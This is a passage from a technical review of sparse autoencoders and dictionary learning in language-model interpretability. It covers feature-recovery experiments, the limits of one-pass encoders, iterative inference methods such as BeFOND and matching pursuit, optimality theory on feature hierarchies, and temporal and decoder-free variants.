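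The test was strict because it required a latent to ignore wording completely and classified each latent by the strongest effect of any method of inserting tokens. Words such as "therefore" may also be part of how a model represents reasoning. The results show that a difference in activity between two kinds of text is not enough to label a latent, but for these reasons they do not show that the models lack representations of reasoning.

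### A test in which recovery failed

Researchers can compare a learned dictionary with the true features when they use artificial data. In Conjecture's 2022 experiment, a simple autoencoder had recovered nearly all the true directions. Plascencia followed a stricter protocol with 256 features in 64 dimensions and an average of up to eight features active at once. In most settings, some features occurred only when a "parent" feature did. A learned atom counted as a match only if its cosine similarity with a true feature was at least 0.95.

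None of the 200 runs recovered the whole dictionary. Together they produced 215 of 51,200 possible matches, or 0.42%, yet the autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly. In the setting that had come closest, training for twice as long or using a more usual training procedure made almost no difference. Doubling the number of latents helped most, but raised the share of matches to only 3.6%.

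In theory, the best solution to the sparse coding objective merges a parent with its child, as in the example of the dog. No run produced such a merger by Plascencia's definition, and the runs also did not recover features that always occurred independently. Trained autoencoders may therefore not reach the solutions the theory describes.

The learned codes were also barely sparse. In one setting, inputs contained about six features on average, but about 78 latents were active, which exceeded the number of dimensions in the data. Many of these activations may have been tiny, since any value above 10^-8 counted as active. The strongest penalty, 0.01, was small compared with feature strengths of 1 to 2. All the autoencoders used plain rectified units, without the later remedies for shrinkage or dead latents. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee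 the right atoms, but weak evidence about well-tuned modern autoencoders. Plascencia does not claim that recovery is impossible, and it might be achieved with a better inference step than a single-pass encoder.

### Discovery without true units

A dictionary could be useful even if its latents are not the model's own units. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend sparse autoencoders on these grounds in *Position*. They accept that the method has done poorly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or produce. Across 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing the names of basketball players, classifiers that used latents did no better than those that used the model's raw activations. In a test covering 500 concepts, prompting and fine-tuning were better than sparse autoencoders at making a model write about a chosen subject. After such results, Google DeepMind's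 interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these tasks test sparse autoencoders where they are weak. A reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations, so a classifier trained on raw activations starts with an advantage. But someone has to name the concept before that classifier can be trained. An autoencoder can list candidate concepts when nobody knows what to look for. In one application, researchers asked which concepts predict how many people click on a news headline. The answer might be a familiar concept such as "surprise", but the researchers did not have to think of it beforehand.

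This defence is convincing when the result can be checked without the autoencoder. For example, people can label new headlines for surprise and see whether surprise predicts clicks. That test works even if "surprise" is not a true unit of the model or another run would have divided the concept differently. Since runs can produce different candidates, it may help to combine the candidates from several runs.

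The argument is weaker when the aim is to explain the model itself. Peng, Movva and colleagues also count it as a success that researchers have used sparse features to trace how a language model adds numbers or plans a line of verse. Such an explanation is correct only if the model uses the concept, so researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes as predicted. Auditing a model for deception is harder still, because the result depends on what the list of features leaves out.

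### A theory of atomic features

Others have defended the idea of true units by trying to make it testable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds every vector from at most K of M atomic features, and that every combination of K features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can then describe every vector exactly with fewer than K atoms. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K of them for some inputs. Hillar and Sommer had compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

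The assumption that strengths vary independently favors separate atoms for colours and shapes. The dictionary with an atom for "red square" needed just one active latent because red and square were always equally strong. If an input has red at strength 1 and square at strength 2, no multiple of that atom describes it.

Real dictionaries are probably too small to contain every atomic feature, and their reconstructions are inexact. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that under further conditions, including the right level of sparsity, a small dictionary still recovers the most common atomic features, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. They illustrate this with a person who has a limited vocabulary and often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the pair would save space at first. But to describe a tree alone, the person would have to combine that word with a second word meaning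 "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" soon become more useful.

They derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

- Features in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with some 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes.
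- Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text should share features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% matched across pairs of datasets, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
- Broad features that disappear through splitting should return when the dictionary is large enough. In three hierarchies, one of them geographical, recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, recovery of the broad feature fell and then rose again.

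The third prediction is the most informative, because the usual account of splitting gives no reason to expect a broad feature to return. The first two fit the new theory but could have other explanations, since any method that favors common patterns might find some of them repeatedly. They also leave many latents without a match. Stable latents in GPT-2 were more active than unstable ones, which also fits the theory, but that experiment used vectors for individual tokens, where the theory's predictions have not yet been tested as thoroughly.

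Plascencia's results do not contradict the theory, because the codes were far denser than it allows. But the results show that an autoencoder can have a very low reconstruction error without meeting the theory's conditions. Nobody knows the right value of K for a real model, so a researcher cannot tell from the error alone whether the guarantee applies.

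## The return of lateral inhibition and iterative inference, 2024–2026

Plascencia's autoencoders reconstructed their data almost perfectly from the wrong atoms, and one possible cause was the encoder, which computes each latent in a single pass. Olshausen and Field's inference step had instead let similar atoms compete until the coefficients settled. From 2024, researchers tried to measure the effect of using a single pass and to restore that competition. They disagreed about how much of the problem comes from the encoder and how much from the dictionary.

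### What one pass cannot compute

In 2024 Charlie O'Neill and colleagues showed that a one-pass encoder generally falls short of the best sparse code, a shortfall known as the amortization gap. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to most encoders in use.

Their proof assumes that each feature is on or off independently of the others, and that an input is the sum of the active atoms plus Gaussian noise. An ideal encoder would then output the exact probability that each feature is on. Suppose an encoder computes each latent as a function of one weighted sum of the input. If a feature's atom overlaps another without being parallel to it, no choice of weights, bias and function gives the exact probability for every input.

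Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a wet lawn. Rain adds 2 to the lawn's wetness and 3 to the roof's, so its atom is (2, 3). A sprinkler wets only the lawn, so its atom is (2, 0). Each has a prior probability of 10%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. If the lawn's wetness is 2 and the roof's is 1.5, halfway between the roof's typical dry and wet values, rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 29%. If the roof's wetness is 3 instead, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%.

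The roof is therefore evidence about the sprinkler only while rain is in doubt. Once rain is nearly certain or nearly ruled out, only the lawn matters. The right weighting of lawn and roof changes with the input, but a one-pass encoder applies the same weights every time. The best such encoder Vafaii and colleagues could fit gave the sprinkler probabilities of 14% and 6%.

The proof covers rectified units, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. It does not cover TopK, in which the other totals help determine whether a latent is active. But TopK can also make errors. In the earlier example of two atoms with an overlap of 0.6, an input consisting only of atom 1 produces totals of 1 and 0.6, and TopK with k = 2 would keep both. The proof also does not show how large the errors are in a real model or how much they matter.

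### Encoder or dictionary?

A perfect inference procedure is of little use if the atoms are wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated errors in inference from errors in the atoms by using artificial data whose true features they knew. They also made the test harder than usual by withholding some combinations of features from training. For example, an autoencoder might see features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. It could then learn to detect feature 1 partly through feature 2, and testing it on 1 and 3 together would expose the mistake.

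They first ran an iterative sparse coding algorithm with the true dictionary. A classifier then used the resulting codes to tell whether one feature exceeded half strength. It was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the vectors still contained that information.

Next, they kept the dictionaries of trained sparse autoencoders but replaced the encoders with the same iterative algorithm. Recovery of the features hardly improved, whether the algorithm started from zero or from the original encoder's output, because the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions. If training has produced a single atom (0.71, 0.71) where the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), either feature on its own gives that atom a coefficient of 0.71, so no inference procedure can tell the two features apart.

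More data helped classic dictionary learning with iterative inference, but the autoencoders still recovered features poorly. In a test with 100 features, 47 dimensions and up to ten features active at once, dictionary learning's recovery score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 examples. But it failed on larger problems. With 5,000 features, its atoms had a cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones, and it recovered features about as badly as the autoencoders did.

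Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the dictionary is the bottleneck. The experiment supports this for dictionaries that have finished training, but it doesn't rule out the encoder as a cause of their flaws. During training, the code for each input determines which atoms move and in which direction, so an encoder that activates the wrong one of two overlapping latents also corrupts the update to that latent's atom. Classic dictionary learning used iterative inference throughout training and learned good atoms when there were few features, which fits this explanation. It failed with many features, so iterative inference alone is not sufficient.

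The true features of real activations are unknown, so they could compare only how well classifiers performed with each method's codes. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 atoms, classic dictionary learning beat a TopK autoencoder on all eight text-classification datasets, with an average accuracy of 95.8% against 94.6%. Classifiers using the raw activations averaged 95.6%. This suggests that per-input inference is practical at that size, but none of the datasets withheld combinations of concepts, the condition under which autoencoders had failed on artificial data.

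### Matching pursuit in an autoencoder

Another group trained the dictionary together with a better inference procedure, matching pursuit. Each choice of atom in matching pursuit depends on the earlier ones, so an atom that merely resembles one already chosen is much less likely to be chosen too.

According to Vafaii and colleagues, Valérie Costa and colleagues found in 2025 that an autoencoder of this kind can capture hierarchical features. After the procedure subtracts a broad feature such as "animal", the remainder can reveal a narrower one such as "dog". A user can also choose how sparse the code is, without retraining, by stopping after more or fewer steps.

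David Chanin, who had described feature absorption in 2024, tested the method on Gemma-2-2B in December 2025. The method reconstructed the activations better than ordinary autoencoders, but its latents were worse at detecting known concepts and training took much longer. Chanin advised against using it as a first choice for interpretability.

Later results were also mixed. Vafaii and colleagues describe experiments by Sun and colleagues (2026) in which extra rounds of inference on a fixed BatchTopK dictionary improved reconstruction but barely changed its scores for detecting concepts. In a TopK autoencoder on Gemma, replacing the encoder with iterative inference made feature splitting worse. On the smaller Pythia-160M, however, iterative inference made latents more selective for chosen concepts and generally more effective at changing the model's output. Because these studies used different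 models, dictionaries and tests, they do not establish when iteration helps, but they do show that features still need to be tested when reconstruction improves.

### BeFOND's recurrent inhibition

Chanin and Olshausen both later helped build BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues introduced in October 2026. BeFOND treats each latent as on or off and, without an encoder, estimates the probability r that the latent is on. It starts from how often the latent is usually active and revises the estimate over repeated steps.

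In the simplest version, with noise of variance 1, the estimates for an input settle where

log(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)) = cᵢ + bᵢ − ½‖φᵢ‖² − Σ Gᵢⱼrⱼ,

with the sum running over all the other latents. The left side is the log-odds that latent i is on, and cᵢ is its log-odds before seeing the input. As in sparse coding, bᵢ is the match between the input and atom φᵢ, and Gᵢⱼ is the overlap between two atoms. The last term is lateral inhibition. It has nearly the same form as in the locally competitive algorithm, except that each latent inhibits others in proportion to its probability instead of its strength.

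For the wet roof, the first three terms, adjusted for the noise, give the sprinkler log-odds of −0.38, or a probability of 41%. Its overlap with rain, also adjusted, is 3.63, and the probability of rain settles at 97%. Inhibition therefore lowers the sprinkler's log-odds by 3.53, to about −3.9, or a probability of 2%. The exact probability is 3%.

When the roof is half wet, BeFOND gives rain and the sprinkler a probability of 23% each instead of the correct 29%. Running inference longer does not remove this error, because BeFOND estimates a separate probability for each latent and cannot represent that rain and the sprinkler are alternatives. Averaged over all inputs, its probabilities were still closer to the exact ones than those of the best one-pass encoder. Vafaii and colleagues proved that BeFOND must eventually become more accurate than the best one-pass encoder if the overlaps are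 not too strong. With stronger overlaps, inference can settle on different explanations depending on where it starts, and the guarantee no longer holds.

To test the inhibition directly, they removed the interactions between latents. The data packed 16,384 features into as few as 256 dimensions, and BeFOND had 4,096 latents. At 256 dimensions, the score for how closely learned atoms matched true ones was 0.28 without interactions and 0.69 with the suppressive ones. Atoms that point in partly opposite directions excite each other because G is negative for them. Keeping only this excitation activated almost the entire dictionary and left the score at 0.28. The experiment used a single random start, but the difference is large, and removing the interactions had a larger effect as the overlap between features increased.

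### Learning rare features

BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. Suppose one isolated feature is active in 10% of inputs and another in 0.1%, and both atoms are equally far from their targets. Averaged over the data, the correction to the rarer atom is 100 times smaller, so ordinary gradient descent takes 100 times as long to remove the same share of its error. Most sparse autoencoders train with Adam, which rescales the correction to each weight by the typical size of its recent corrections. Vafaii and colleagues proved that, in an idealized case, Adam still leaves at least a tenfold difference.

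BeFOND approximately divides the correction by the latent's expected frequency of activation, while also accounting for latents that are active together. Both atoms then approach their targets at the same speed. The compensation is exact only if the expected activity matches the activity that inference finds in the current batch. DeSieno's conscience dealt with neglected units by making every unit win equally often, whereas BeFOND lets a rare feature stay rare and still learn quickly.

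In another experiment, BeFOND had one latent for each of 16,384 artificial features. After 1,000 updates, it both matched the true features and detected the rarest quarter of them better than two versions with ordinary dictionary updates did after 100,000. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so the versions also differed in other settings.

Comparisons with other methods suggest that iteration alone does not explain BeFOND's results. The next table gives the average match between learned and true atoms, where 1 is perfect. Atoms overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. "Mean-field" also runs 20 rounds of probabilistic inference, but it trains its dictionary with Adam.

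| | 1,536 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 384 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mean-field | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

JumpReLU, which uses a one-pass encoder, did at least as well as matching pursuit at all three sizes. At 256 dimensions, however, matching pursuit scored 0.68, JumpReLU 0.56, and the mean-field method 0.47. Competition during inference seems to matter most when features overlap heavily, and some forms of it work much better than others.

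### Results on Gemma and their cost

Vafaii and colleagues compared dictionaries of 524,288 latents each on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. One test used a single latent to classify texts. Another, called disentanglement, averaged how often editing latents changed a chosen attribute and how often it left other attributes alone. For instance, an edit might have to change the country the model associates with a city but not the language spoken there.

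| | Training tokens | One-latent accuracy | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.773 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.743 |
| Mean-field | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

Gemma Scope is a set of JumpReLU autoencoders that Google had already released. BeFOND improves disentanglement substantially but one-latent accuracy only slightly. A narrower Gemma Scope dictionary, with 131,000 latents, reached an accuracy of 0.781, less than a percentage point below BeFOND. With five latents instead of one, the methods differed even less.

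BeFOND also gained more from a larger dictionary. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, its disentanglement score rose from 0.786 to 0.827, and its one-latent accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for BatchTopK. This is consistent with the larger dictionary having room for rare features that the other methods learned too slowly. But the experiments that isolated inhibition and the correction for rare features used artificial data, so it is unclear how much each contributed on Gemma.

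At the largest size, BeFOND took 989 seconds to train on about a million tokens with eight high-end graphics processors, compared with 70 seconds for BatchTopK. Across sizes, it took 12 to 14 times as long. The mean-field method needed only 78 seconds, so repeated inference doesn't necessarily make training slow. BeFOND sometimes runs more steps, and each dictionary update requires extra calculations. But it also needs far less data, matching Gemma Scope's one-latent accuracy at the same width after about 6 million tokens, so the slower training may be worthwhile for some uses. Inference still takes extra computation after training, since every new activation vector needs several rounds.

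### Competition as a condition of the best code

Competition can also follow from the sparse coding objective without being designed into a network. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (June 2026), Dorrell started from the objective alone, with nonnegative coefficients and no encoder, and asked what must be true of a code if no small change to any latent's activity can lower the loss.

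Raising a latent's activity improves the reconstruction if its atom matches part of the input that the other latents haven't reconstructed, but it also increases the sparsity penalty. At the optimum, these effects balance for active latents, while for inactive ones the improvement would be too small to outweigh the added penalty. For atoms of length 1, rearranging this condition gives exactly the settled state of the locally competitive algorithm. Dorrell calls the result "essentially a rederivation", but it also shows that any optimal code must look as if its latents had competed, whatever procedure produced it.

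A one-pass encoder can reach such an optimum when the atoms are at right angles, and in some other cases where no two atoms have a positive inner product. This condition allows at most twice as many atoms as dimensions. In a plane, for example, the atoms could point up, down, left and right. The dictionaries that researchers train on language models often have many times more atoms than dimensions.

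The same approach leads to a less welcome conclusion about hierarchies. Suppose a dictionary has latents for "dog" and "labrador" whose atoms have overlap G. Dividing the labrador latent's activity by its average and subtracting 1 gives a normalized activity that equals −1 when the latent is silent. Dorrell proved that in an optimal code, −G must lie within the range of this normalized activity over the inputs for which the dog latent is silent.

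If the two features were independent, the labrador latent would range from −1 to well above 1 on those inputs, so any overlap would be possible. But if every labrador is a dog, the labrador latent is always silent when the dog latent is, so its only value on those inputs is −1. G must then be 1, and the two atoms must be identical. A strict hierarchy of two different atoms is therefore never optimal. Splitting and absorption both avoid the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive, for example by silencing "dog" whenever the animal is a labrador.

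Dorrell checked this condition on a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair violated it on text like the autoencoder's training data. Some pairs did violate it when Dorrell applied the autoencoder to French or German text, computer code, or other layers of the model. For example, one latent that responded to French loan words in English text became active very widely in French, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active. The condition is necessary for a dictionary to be optimal, but not sufficient.

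This limits what better inference can achieve under the standard objective, because even the optimal code does not represent both a general concept and its special cases. Matryoshka autoencoders address this by changing the objective. BeFOND also uses a different objective, so Dorrell's condition does not apply to it directly.

### Competition without a decoder

Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, dropped reconstruction altogether. In this model, each unit outputs a distance d, and a lower distance means a better match with the input. The main part of the loss is

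−log Σ exp(−dⱼ),

which is low if at least one unit matches well. The derivative of this loss with respect to a unit's distance is that unit's share of the total Σ exp(−dⱼ). If three units have distances of 0, 1 and 2, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, and training pulls them toward the input in those proportions. The rule resembles the leaky learning of Rumelhart and Zipser, in which losers also learned but more slowly.

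On its own, the loss has a useless solution in which every distance is zero for every input. When Oursland trained 64 units on images of handwritten digits with only this loss, all 64 died this way. A penalty on low variance kept every unit alive but left them nearly identical. Adding a penalty on correlations between units reduced a measure of redundancy from 1,875 to 29. Adjustable thresholds and anti-Hebbian inhibition had served the same two purposes in Földiák's network.

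The finished model learned whole digits, much as competitive networks do. A simple classifier was 93.4% accurate on its outputs, compared with 90.3% on those of a basic sparse autoencoder of the same width and about 92% on raw pixels.

Competition was probably not responsible for this. When Oursland removed the competitive loss and kept only the two penalties, there were still no dead units and the redundancy was 28. Competition was also very soft in the full model, where the measured shares were spread as widely as if about 47 of the 64 units shared each input equally. Since 64 units cannot form an overcomplete code for images of 784 pixels, the experiment does not show whether the method could separate features in superposition.

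### Structure over time

Besides leaving out inhibition, simple sparse autoencoders process each token's vector separately, although what a model represents at one word depends heavily on the words before it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, made the assumption behind this explicit by interpreting the sparse coding objective probabilistically, as Harpur had done for images. Because the penalty is summed over tokens, it amounts to assuming that the concepts active at one token are independent of those active at the next. It also assumes that the number of active concepts does not tend to grow as a text goes on.

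Neither assumption held for the two language models they examined. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with a token's position in the text, and the vectors for the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. If a code allows fewer active latents than are needed to describe the data, it has to use different sets of latents even for nearby points, which may be one source of feature splitting.

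Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each vector into a part that the context predicts and a new part perpendicular to it. If the current vector is (3, 4) and the context gives the direction (1, 0), the predictable part is (3, 0) and the new part is (0, 4). A learned attention mechanism computes the direction from earlier tokens, and the method sparsely encodes the new part. This recalls Barlow's proposal that sensory relays should use few impulses to signal what is already expected.

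Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable part tracked the events in a story and correctly handled "garden path" sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure. Existing sparse autoencoders did poorly on these tasks. The results show that the method captures something ordinary autoencoders miss, but they don't show that it is better for every purpose, because the tasks were chosen to depend on context.

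### Order among latents and sparse connections

Kohonen's maps gave each unit a position and neighbours. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has no such order, because shuffling its latents together with their weights leaves the loss unchanged. The same is true of BeFOND, whose inhibition depends only on the overlap between atoms. Oursland compares the decoder-free model to a self-organizing map, but the model's units have no neighbours. Matryoshka autoencoders order their latents in a limited way, with broader features first. A map would go further by placing related latents side by side, which might help a person browse half a million of them.

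Other researchers have returned to applying constraints while the network itself trains. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) added several to small networks, including lateral inhibition, the removal of connections, and homeostasis, which regulates how much each unit is used. Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training examples and performing well on new ones. In one task, the network received a string of zeros and ones and had to report whether a few undisclosed positions held an odd number of ones.

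Homeostasis helped the most and the most consistently, followed by sparser connections. Lateral inhibition had a smaller or less consistent effect. This suggests that the self-adjusting thresholds of the 1980s and 1990s may deserve as much attention as the inhibition that accompanied them. But Leon used tiny networks and measured how well they generalized, not whether people could interpret their units.

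Sparse connections are different from sparse activity, since a network can have few connections and many active units, or the reverse. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most weights held at zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. The parts of the model responsible for simple tasks became easier to trace, but sparser weights made the models less capable. In Anthropic's 2023 example, which concerned sparse activity, a unit does better by responding to two unrelated features. Limiting connections could discourage this, because the unit may need separate connections to detect each feature.

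### Local learning and binding

Local learning rules, such as Hebbian learning, change each connection using only signals available at that connection. Researchers still study these rules in brain-inspired networks. Leon describes e-prop, a 2020 method for networks of spiking units. It updates each connection using a local record of recent activity and a signal about the error in the task.

Recent work on dictionaries has made less use of local learning rules. Standard sparse autoencoders rely on backpropagation through the encoder. BeFOND avoids backpropagating through its rounds of inference, but its correction for rare features uses statistics on how all the latents are active together, so the update to one atom is not local. Olshausen and Field's original rule, which moves an atom by its coefficient times the remaining error, was closer to local. Locality matters for a model of the brain,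 but someone who only wants to interpret a language model has little reason to require it.

The binding problem is harder to set aside. If a model's vector for a red square and a green circle is the sum of four feature directions, even a perfect dictionary cannot show which colour belongs to which shape. None of the inference methods described here changes that. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested methods on new combinations of features, but measured only whether a method could tell which features were present.

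The vectors that these methods decompose cannot carry von der Malsburg's synchronized firing. Temporal Feature Analysis uses the order of tokens, but that is a different kind of timing. A dictionary could still keep the objects apart with atoms for features in particular roles, such as "red, first object", but only if the language model gives those roles separate directions.
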